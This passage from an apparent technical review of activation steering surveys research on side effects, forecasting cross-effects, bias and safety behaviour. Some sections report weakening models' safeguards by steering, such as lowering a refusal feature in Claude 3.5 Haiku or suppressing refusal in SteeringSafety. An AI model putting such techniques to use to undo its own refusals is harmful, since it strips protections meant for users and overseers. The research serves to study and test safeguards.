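A tester who checks 67 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold should expect to flag about three of them even if steering affects none. Corrections for multiple comparisons require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reports 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero for steering in each direction at a low strength. After Holm's correction, both p-values were 0.0549, so neither result met the study's threshold.

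Checking results repeatedly creates a similar problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating in advance which prompts and interventions an average is meant to cover. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate that average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but only if the tester fixes the number of runs beforehand. A tester who checks after every hundred runs and stops when the result is favourable needs wider intervals to account for the repeated checks.

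### A matrix of side effects

In August 2026, Ong, Sim and colleagues combined most of these elements on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed all the others in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The behaviours included empathy, initiative, refusal strictness and the tendency to write tests for code.

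For each behaviour, the researchers built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer, at every token. They used 96 evaluation prompts, 16 from each of six groups: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a change in behaviour shows up only on prompts where that behaviour could occur. For example, testing a model only on recipes to summarise would not reveal a change in how strictly it refuses requests.

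For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of coefficients that left the text coherent. They chose five evenly spaced values in that range and generated four answers to every prompt at each value. With 67 behaviours, 96 prompts and 20 answers per prompt, they generated about 128,000 answers per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

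Each entry in the resulting cross-effect matrix is an average slope. Let sⱼₚ(α, σ) be the score of behaviour j on prompt p when the coefficient is α and the random seed is σ. For steered behaviour i, the slope on one prompt is

βᵢⱼₚ = Σ (α − ᾱ) sⱼₚ(α, σ) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the mean coefficient and the sums run over all coefficients and seeds. The matrix entry is the mean over the P = 96 prompts:

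Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σₚ βᵢⱼₚ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficients are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and that the answers, one at each coefficient, score 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is 0.017 / 0.001, or 17 points per unit of coefficient. Since vectors have different usable ranges, Ong and colleagues multiply each entry by the width of the range. Here the width is 0.04, so the change is 17 × 0.04, or 0.68 points.

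The ranges run from negative to positive coefficients, so these figures measure the change from strong steering in one direction to strong steering in the other. If the response is close to linear, steering the unsteered model only in the positive direction should produce about half the reported change. The response was mostly close to linear, although the researchers detected slight curvature more often than chance would produce.

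Only vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted counted as sources of side effects, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. For each remaining entry, the researchers used a t-test to check whether the average of the 96 slopes differed from zero. Each Gemma model required 3,432 tests, of which about 170 would pass at the 5% level even if steering had no side effects. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false findings among those reported at or below 5%.

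### What the matrix contains

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The test could not reliably detect effects much below 0.1, so the typical change over all pairs is smaller than this median.

Some effects were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

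Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. This control was small compared with the rest of the study, covering six cells with a single seed. Unlike Luo and colleagues' control, it did not match the directions by how much they disturbed neutral text. Still, the study's median effect was around thirty times larger, which is hard to attribute to disturbance alone.

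The matrix was also fairly repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt it from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. Scores from a second judge model, from another family, closely matched the first judge's on the answers it rescored. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two rankings reached the preset level of agreement for only four behaviours. The matrix is therefore better evidence of how a judge model's scores change than of what a human reader would notice.

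A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. In this pattern, each steering vector has one number, each measured behaviour has another, and the predicted effect of the vector on the behaviour is the product of the two. If a vector's number is 2, a behaviour with the number 0.3 is predicted to rise by 0.6, and one with −0.2 to fall by 0.4. The pattern contrasts elaboration with terseness. Vectors that increase initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation tend to reduce punchy writing and minimal answers, and vice versa.

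This pattern seems to reflect what steering does to the content of the answers, rather than their length or a judge that treats many of the 67 behaviours as the same thing. On unsteered answers, the leading pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix.

About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers subtracted the effect of verbosity. Verbosity accounted for more than half of the effects on core safety behaviours on Qwen2.5-7B, but less than half on the two Gemma models. Correcting a Gemma vector for verbosity could therefore leave most of its safety effects in place.

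### Why comparing vectors fails

Measuring a whole matrix takes a lot of work, so developers often compare the vectors themselves instead. If the vector for some harmless behaviour has a low cosine similarity to the vector for refusal, they assume that steering that behaviour will not change refusal.

Steering towards one concept can affect a second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. Cosine similarity cannot show this difference because it is the same in either order. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs in which both effects were significant, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%. Nearly all of these pairs kept both signs when the researchers split the prompts into random halves, so noise is not a good explanation.

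If steering A raises B but steering B lowers A, no symmetric similarity score can predict both effects correctly, because f(vᵢ, vⱼ) = f(vⱼ, vᵢ) gives the same prediction for both. For example, if the effects are +0.4 and −0.3, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.05, which is off by 0.35 in each case.

The interference formula from superposition, α(wᵢ·wⱼ), is symmetric too, because it uses the same direction to push a feature and to read it. When these directions differ, two features can affect each other with opposite signs. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model reads A along (1, −0.5) and B along (0.5, 1). Steering A raises the reading of B by 0.5, while steering B lowers the reading of A by 0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no interaction.

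Cosine similarity predicted the full matrix poorly, explaining 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models on behaviours held out of the fit. The best of five variants reached 23%, but the variant that worked best on the Gemma models was not the best on Qwen2.5-7B, so choosing a variant requires measuring the matrix that cosine similarity was meant to replace. Similarity to the refusal vector did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine similarity to a safety direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

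The result is consistent with work on a different kind of steering. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) changed which of a model's specialised subnetworks, or experts, processed each token. Promoting the experts for one concept also made words for some other concepts more likely, and the overlap between the concepts' sets of experts did not predict which other concepts were affected.

Simple measurements of a vector don't reliably predict even its effect on the target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well the vector worked. However, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that better-separated data gave more effective steering. The relationship holds in some settings at best, so a developer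 can't assume it in a new one.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats pushing and reading differently. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, about a hundredth of what the matrix required, and has four steps:

1. Record the activations for these answers at the layer where steering would take place and at a second layer four or five layers later.
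2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe rⱼ, a direction along which the later activation predicts the judge's score.
4. Carry the steering vector forward with W and read the result with the probe.

The predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

Carrying the vector forward through the layers before the probe can change the prediction's sign. Suppose vᵢ = (1, 0), the layers in between turn it into Wvᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe is rⱼ = (−0.2, 0.5). The probe gives −0.2 on the original vector, so steering appears to suppress the behaviour, but it gives −0.12 + 0.4 = 0.28 on the carried vector, so steering should increase it.

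The researchers held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared its predicted side effects with the measured ones. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the effects in exactly the right order and about 0 if it is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
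| Probe applied directly to the vector | Unsteered answers | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied to the carried vector | Unsteered answers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real change in activations | A steered run | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Effects copied from the most similar vector | The measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | – | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

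The forecast improves on cosine similarity in all three models but stays far below the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could reliably detect in unsteered text. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlation falls to between 0.22 and 0.30.

The forecast does better at predicting an effect's direction. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right among its own top tenth, and on matched cases the forecast's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance in any single model. A clearer advantage is that the forecast can be applied to more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, while cosine similarity needs a working steering vector for it.

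The forecast is poor at finding the largest side effects. Its top tenth contained only about a fifth of the actual top tenth. If a tester audits the five behaviours the forecast ranks highest for a vector, 25% to 34% of them will be among the largest effects. Choosing the five behaviours that change most under other vectors raises this to 42% to 54%, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. A tester who already has a matrix for the model would do better to choose behaviours to check from the matrix and use the forecast for the likely direction of each change.

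Most of the forecast's error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the carried vector with the real change in activations noticeably improved the forecast in only one model, as the table shows. A probe's direction reflects what accompanies a behaviour in ordinary text, and the model may not use that direction to produce the behaviour.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports an extreme form of this mismatch in the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention component. Some directions separated texts that showed a concept from texts that did not, yet the model consistently expressed the concept less when those directions were added. Later heads then responded as they do when the concept is absent. The researchers used those responses to identify which vectors to reverse, without having to generate any text.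 Reversing them improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. A tester could use the same kind of check on side effects, as a step between a forecast and a full measurement.

### Effects through the target and effects around it

Each matrix entry is the total effect that steering one behaviour has on another. It does not distinguish effects that come through the change in the targeted behaviour from effects that bypass it. Only effects that bypass the target make an intervention fat-handed.

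Ong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. Two possible explanations would produce the same matrix entry. Short answers may leave out the detail that makes a writer sound expert, in which case any method that shortened the answers equally would have the same effect. Or the concision vector may overlap with a direction for technical language and suppress that language regardless of answer length.

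A third possibility is that two behaviours overlap by definition, so that one cannot change without the other. The researchers looked for pairs that almost never scored high together in unsteered text. Such pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, almost exactly their share of all pairs. This suggests that mutually exclusive definitions do not explain the matrix, but it does not rule out subtler overlaps.

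Opposite signs also don't show whether steering directly changes anything besides its target. A more thorough answer gives a model more occasions to admit uncertainty, while a model that dwells on its uncertainty may cover less ground, so both effects could result entirely from changes in the target concepts. The forecast has the same limitation, because W carries forward whatever the intervening layers usually compute, including the ordinary consequences of the target concept.

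One easy test is to raise the target by the same amount in different ways, such as with a prompt and with several vectors built from different data. Suppose each method raises concision by 0.8 points, and the expertise score falls by 0.2 with the prompt, 0.2 with one vector and 0.5 with another. Then at least one method must affect expertise by a route other than concision. Equal falls would suggest that the change in concision itself lowers the expertise score, although all the methods might instead lower it by the same other route.

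### An experiment that would separate them

A more direct experiment would hold the target concept constant, as in the blood-pressure example. The tester would need a set of directions T that carries the concept from the steered layer onwards, and would first have to check T with exchanges like those in RAVEL.

The tester should also give the model a fixed text instead of letting it write its own. Once a steered model writes a short sentence, that sentence influences the next one, and the tester can no longer hold concision constant by editing activations. The tester could measure how much more probability the model assigns to an expert continuation of the text than to a plain one of the same length. The experiment then compares four runs, shown here with invented scores for two possible results.

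| Run | Mostly bypasses the target | Mostly mediated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Steered | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Steered, with T restored to its unsteered values | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Unsteered, with T set to its steered values | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Steering lowers the score by 0.6 in both columns. In the first column, 0.5 of the 0.6 drop remains when the target is held at its unsteered values, so most of the effect does not go through the target. In the second, changing the target alone produces 0.5 of the drop. If the two parts did not add up to the total, the target and the other route would be interacting, and there would be no single correct way to divide the effect between them.

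The result depends on how well T captures the target concept. If T misses part of the concept, some effects that the concept mediates survive the restoration and appear to bypass the concept. If T includes other concepts, the restoration removes their effects as well and exaggerates mediation. The tester can repeat the runs with random sets containing the same number of directions, and can check that restoring T returns the target behaviour to its unsteered level. For pairs like country and language, which no method in RAVEL could separate, the experiment may have no clear answer. Restoring T during steering might also create combinations of activations that the model never produces naturally.

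Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show that part of this is feasible in a simple case in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal value for this bit and left the written text alone. The model's next prediction followed from the edited bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. For edits of the same kind elsewhere in the activation, the figure was about 2%. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed as the rule required, so the model was applying the rule to the edited state rather than just outputting an answer supplied by the edit.

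There is no such rule for what should follow from a more concise state, and ordinary steering vectors behaved differently. Shih and colleagues added vectors for tasks such as translation at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. When the subtraction came early, the steering effect disappeared entirely. If a vector had quickly set up a lasting state for its task, early subtraction would have removed the leftover push and kept that state, making it easy to isolate mediated effects.

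In two closely examined settings, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without the task, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that typical length. These were selected cases, one task in each of two models, but they suggest that a vector can change the target behaviour without recreating the internal state that normally produces it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly distinguishes between controlling a concept in the output and changing the internal variable that the model uses to compute it. If a vector only controls the output, the tester would have to define the target as the behaviour itself and hold that constant, since there may be no internal concept for the side effects to pass through.

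## Reported effects on knowledge, social bias and safety behaviour

Many of the 67 behaviours in the matrix concern style, such as how often a model gives examples. A developer choosing a steering vector may care more about whether it makes the model less knowledgeable, more prejudiced or easier to misuse. Researchers have reported all of these effects, but some of their tests could detect only general damage, not a specific change in another behaviour.

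In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve. If a developer steers a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, the model should still write fluently and answer unrelated questions. It should also refuse harmful requests, even when a user tries to trick it into complying. A test of general knowledge doesn't measure refusal, so the model could pass that test even if steering had made it unsafe.

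### Knowledge and fluency

A few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added a constant amount along each feature's direction, using steering factors from −20 to 20, and measured the model's accuracy on the standard benchmarks MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

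Accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that the loss of knowledge depended mainly on steering strength, since features about abortion, gender and neutrality would otherwise be unlikely to have the same range.

Raising the steering factor from −5 to 5 had large effects on the model's political answers. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and a feature for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47 points. So if steering with these two features is harmless in this range, that is not because it does very little.

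The objection is more convincing for a feature about immigration, which changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points over the same range. So the fact that the model kept its general knowledge under this feature is only weak evidence that steering is selective. Like the figures for the 67 behaviours, these figures compare answers steered in opposite directions, not steered answers with unsteered ones.

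The benchmarks may also have missed small losses of knowledge in the range from −5 to 5, where the researchers found no large loss. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, and Anthropic acknowledges that the resulting noise limited their ability to detect subtle effects.

Other steering methods of the time, which used autoencoder features, probes and other interpretability tools, also often made the model's text less coherent. Their success varied between features and models, and prompting the model worked better.

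A later benchmark, AxBench, includes this trade-off in its score. As Shi and colleagues describe it, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for expressing the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, an answer that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 0.2 for the concept has an ordinary average of 1.4, but its harmonic mean is

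3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.2) = 0.5.

A method scores poorly on this measure if it leaves the model almost unchanged, or if it fills every answer with the concept and ignores the question. Prompting scored 0.894, difference-of-means vectors 0.239 and autoencoder features 0.165, even though the researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept and method. Stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method they tested.

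Later work suggests that autoencoder steering scored poorly in AxBench partly because AxBench used automatically generated labels to choose features. When Jørgensen and Hansen labelled and selected features with supervision instead, autoencoder steering came close to a fine-tuned model's score, although prompting still did better.

Changing a single feature can also have a large effect on models newer than Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues cite a preliminary report from November 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Lowering one refusal feature raised it to 93%.

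AxBench and the Haiku experiment show how much a method can change the target, and AxBench also shows how much the method reduces general quality. Neither measured selectivity. AxBench did not check whether steering towards one concept also introduced others, and the Haiku report includes no broad test of other behaviours.

### Social bias

Anthropic's researchers measured selectivity by testing every feature on all nine kinds of social bias covered by BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature wasn't necessarily active on text about age. Both increases occurred within the range that had seemed harmless on the knowledge tests.

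The larger effect on age may mean that the feature's label is wrong. BBQ includes questions where the text doesn't give enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. If the feature made the model more willing to guess, several bias scores could rise together even if the model's ideas about gender and age had not changed. "Willingness to guess" would then be a better label, and the rise in age bias would be a result of changing the target concept.

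On the political questions, the anti-abortion feature unexpectedly increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, more than five times the effect of the feature that was supposed to concern immigration. This could happen even if the two features' directions don't overlap. People who oppose abortion are often conservative on other subjects, so a model that expresses one view may go on to express the other.

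In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompts affected both targeted and untargeted topics about as much as feature steering did. A prompt doesn't directly push the activation along a chosen direction, so some of the spread between topics may come from associations the model learned in training. The experiments were too limited to show how much.

Some side effects were beneficial. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while the model's accuracy on BBQ held steady. A developer who wanted a more balanced model would consider these reductions part of the goal.

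Steering vectors have outperformed prompts on several bias benchmarks and on MMLU, but aggregate bias scores can hide which answers steering has changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this when comparing pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed answers unrelated to the stereotype.

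The invented figures below show how this can happen. Suppose a test sorts 100 answers into those that express a stereotype, those that contradict it and those unrelated to it. The bias score is the number of answers that express the stereotype divided by the number that express or contradict it.

| | Before steering | Pretrained model after steering | Fine-tuned model after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
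| Stereotyped answers | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Answers that contradict the stereotype | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Unrelated answers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Bias score | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The bias score improves by 15 points in both models, but the fine-tuned model gives as many stereotyped answers as before. A developer could find the problem by reporting the three counts separately.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. Whatever the cause, the result matters because most people use fine-tuned models. A developer who tests a vector on a pretrained model should test it again after fine-tuning, and should check individual answers as well as the score.

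### Style and persona

The earlier finding that concise models seem less expert comes from prompting rather than steering. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer in one of twelve styles, such as concise, friendly or impartial. A judge model then compared each answer with the same model's answer without the style instruction, and picked the one that showed each of the twelve styles more strongly. A score of 50% would mean the instruction made no difference.

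Answers written to be concise won 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. As in the 67-behaviour matrix, some pairs of traits affected each other in opposite directions. Asking for impartiality made answers seem less empathetic (40.1%), while asking for empathy made them seem more impartial (57.6%). Such asymmetries can therefore arise without a steering vector, either from what it takes to write in a given style or from how the judge understands the words.

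Cho and colleagues tried to use steering to restore a style that had weakened when the model was asked for a different one. They chose five such cases, built a difference-of-means vector for the weakened style in each, and added it while the model followed the original instruction. The scores below are again percentages of comparisons won against an answer written without a style instruction.

| Style in the prompt | Style the vector should restore | Prompted style, without and with the vector | Weakened style, without and with the vector |
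|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 81.2, 36.7 | 28.1, 66.0 |
| Efficient | Helpful | 53.2, 31.5 | 29.1, 94.1 |
| Curious | Empathetic | 82.2, 94.0 | 43.8, 82.0 |
| Engaging | Impartial | 98.2, 94.8 | 30.4, 47.4 |
| Polite | Efficient | 69.7, 95.9 | 44.0, 45.9 |

Restoring expertise made the answers less concise than they were with no request for concision. A prompt that asked for both styles scored higher on both, with 48.2% for concision and 70.9% for expertise. Cho and colleagues suggest that an answer needs a certain length to sound expert, which would mean that concision itself largely caused the loss of expertise.

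In the last row, the vector for efficiency raised efficiency by less than two points but politeness by 26. Cho and colleagues interpret the politeness gain as a sign that the two styles support each other, since a polite and efficient answer may seem more polite than one that wastes the reader's time. But such a small rise in efficiency can hardly explain the gain. The vector may encode some other feature that the judge scores as politeness.

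Cho and colleagues chose the five cases for their strong side effects, so they are not typical. All the answers were first replies to a single message, and the researchers note that side effects might differ in longer conversations with real users. The experiment still tests selectivity, because it measures a second style alongside the intended one.

Bas and Novak (2025) tested a much broader set of targets in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*. Their 50 behaviours ranged from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding difference-of-means vectors at layer 15, and compared the results with those from prompting a model to adopt a given character or trait. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100.

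| What the judge scored | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality but much worse for public figures. Bas and Novak explain this by saying that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply the facts of someone's life. That is plausible, but they tried only one layer, and another might work better for public figures.

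Steering also lowered the general quality of answers. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Steered models often acted out the trait instead of answering the question. Both scores fell steeply as the steering coefficient rose, so a moderate coefficient should lower quality less than these averages suggest.

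Bas and Novak measured the target trait and the general quality of the answers, but not other traits, so their results can't show whether, for example, a vector for extraversion also made the model more agreeable. Incoherent answers wouldn't show that a vector changed other traits, because it could damage grammar without affecting them.

### Safety behaviour

The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures whether steering one safety-related behaviour changes others. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less (make fewer unsupported or contradictory claims) or to show less bias. They also suppressed refusal to test how robust the models' safeguards were. They looked for changes across 18 datasets covering subjects such as flattery, morality, political views and reasoning.

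Two scores summarise the results. Effectiveness measures how much of the possible improvement steering achieved. If a score was y before steering and y′ afterwards, where 1 is perfect, effectiveness is

(y′ − y) / (1 − y).

A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 therefore counts as 0.25, because steering closed a quarter of the gap. Entanglement measures the changes on the n datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √[ (1/n) Σ (y′ⱼ − yⱼ)² ].

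Suppose steering raises the score on one of four such datasets by 0.10, lowers the score on another by 0.10 and leaves the other two unchanged. The average change is zero, but entanglement is √(0.02/4), or about 0.07, because squaring the changes prevents gains from cancelling losses. Improvements also raise entanglement, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that steering did harm.

Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the side effects, because reasoning was the least affected area, with entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours such as flattering users or encouraging them to keep talking. In these areas entanglement exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. Individual results were much worse, with losses of up to 76% on social behaviours.

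Some side effects differed between models. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. When it targeted contradictions of a supplied text, Gemma's answers moved left and Llama's moved right. Suppressing refusal severely worsened Llama's scores on explicit bias and morality but had almost no effect on Qwen's. A developer therefore can't infer steering's side effects in one model from tests on another.

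Side effects also differed between methods on the same model. In Llama, adding a difference-of-means vector and adding the main axis of variation between examples each improved accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts by roughly half. However, the first method made the model contradict supplied texts more often, and the second made it do so less often. These opposite side effects, despite similar gains, suggest that at least one method's side effect was not caused by the accuracy gain itself.

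Siu and colleagues hypothesise that superposition explains the side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly attributes unintended effects across categories of behaviour to shared subspaces, sets of directions that several behaviours have in common. A developer could not use either explanation to predict which way Llama's political answers will move.

Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio is useful only alongside the two numbers that produced it, because a method that does little can still score well if its entanglement is also low. A method with effectiveness of 0.70 and entanglement of 0.10 has a ratio of 7, but so does one with 0.07 and 0.01. One method scored above 7 on bias in two models, although no method closed as much as 20% of the gap there.

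Unrestricted steering would probably have caused larger side effects than those measured. In the main experiments, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they removed this limit, steering against hallucination and steering to suppress refusal became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

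Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, as Siu and colleagues found in one attempt to reduce hallucination in Llama.

This doesn't always happen, even when the target is itself harmful. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, steered three models towards up to eight bad ways of responding to people in distress, such as minimising their feelings or reinforcing paranoia. They wanted models with these faults so they could test protective measures. At the stronger of two settings, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for responses to single messages fell from 4.3 to 3.1 out of 5.

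They then gave each model 520 harmful requests of the kind models are trained to refuse. The percentages they report correspond to the following numbers of unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Milder steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Chia and colleagues conclude that the steering changed the targeted behaviours without compromising the models' general safeguards. The small counts for the two Qwen models support this, although they don't rule out slightly weaker safeguards in the larger one. Llama's improvement is harder to interpret because one of the eight traits includes repeatedly telling the user "I can't help with that", so the steering may have made Llama more likely to refuse in general.

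The experiment also shows that a refusal test isn't a complete test of safety. The steered models treated vulnerable people badly, as intended, but refused nearly all the harmful requests. A developer who relied on the refusal score alone would have judged the steered Llama safer than the original.

### Images and clinical recordings

Cassano and colleagues (2026), as described by Shi and colleagues, examined side effects in image generators. Existing methods multiply autoencoder features by negative numbers to stop a generator from drawing a chosen concept. At typical strengths, a judge model found visible defects in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% to 2% for unmodified generators. Weaker settings left some of the concept in place. This test measures image quality, so it can detect general damage but not whether erasing one concept also removed another.

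Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) measured selectivity directly, using a model that converts clinical recordings into lists of numbers called embeddings. They tested whether they could change one property of a recording, such as whether it looked abnormal, while preserving others, such as the patient's age.

The researchers first ranked an autoencoder's features by how closely each aligned with the target property. To make an abnormal recording look normal, they clamped the highest-ranked features to their average values in normal recordings, then repeated this with a growing share of the features. At each step, they used one probe to read the target property from the edited embedding and others to read the properties that should have stayed the same. They had trained the probes beforehand and kept them fixed, so the probes could not adapt to the edits.

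Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the clamping is selective, the target probe's score should change much more than the other probes' scores. Selectivity is the average gap between target and off-target scores as the share of clamped features grows, minus the gap expected from clamping random features. For example, an average gap of 0.18, with 0.03 expected from random clamping, gives a selectivity of 0.15.

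The model may represent a property in a way that allows selective changes, represent it but entangle it with others, or not represent it at all. The test distinguishes these cases, which a target score alone could confuse. Age and disease were entangled, and the researchers could not suppress either one independently.

This may partly reflect the patients rather than the model. If people with abnormal recordings tend to be older, the average feature values for normal recordings will also reflect younger patients, and clamping to those values will change both properties. Comparing patients of the same age would reduce this problem. A change that the probes detect also might not affect a later diagnosis. The method could still be adapted to language models by clamping more and more of the features associated with a concept while keeping a set of off-target probes fixed.

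## Making the intervention narrower

A steering edit can change untargeted behaviour because it reaches parts of the model unrelated to the target, its vector overlaps with other features, it pushes activations outside their normal range, or it acts on prompts that needed no steering. Researchers have developed remedies for each of these problems. No vector can isolate one feature from all the others, so researchers have to judge a remedy by how much interference it removes and how much it weakens the target effect.

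### Editing fewer components

A vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer. A user can narrow the edit by changing only the attention heads that carry the target concept. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose these heads by testing what each one does to a whole answer. To find the heads that decide between verse and prose, they:

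1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in asking for verse or prose, and record the model's answer to each.
2. Run the model on a prose prompt, but replace one head's output with its output on the matching verse prompt.
3. Measure how probable the recorded verse answer has become relative to the recorded prose answer.
4. Repeat this for every head, rank the heads, and steer only the top few per cent.

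The score for a head Z is

log P(verse answer | prose prompt, Z replaced) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, Z replaced).

They compared this ranking with random choice and with an older method that picks the heads whose outputs best distinguish the two kinds of text. In each case they added difference-of-means vectors to the chosen heads. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the target concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows success rates averaged over 120 combinations of steering strength and share of heads steered.

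| Task | Model | Heads chosen by causal effect | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Qwen-14B | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Verse | OLMo-13B | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Verse | SOLAR-10.7B | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Less sycophancy | Qwen-14B | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| Less sycophancy | OLMo-13B | 70% | 64% | 53% |
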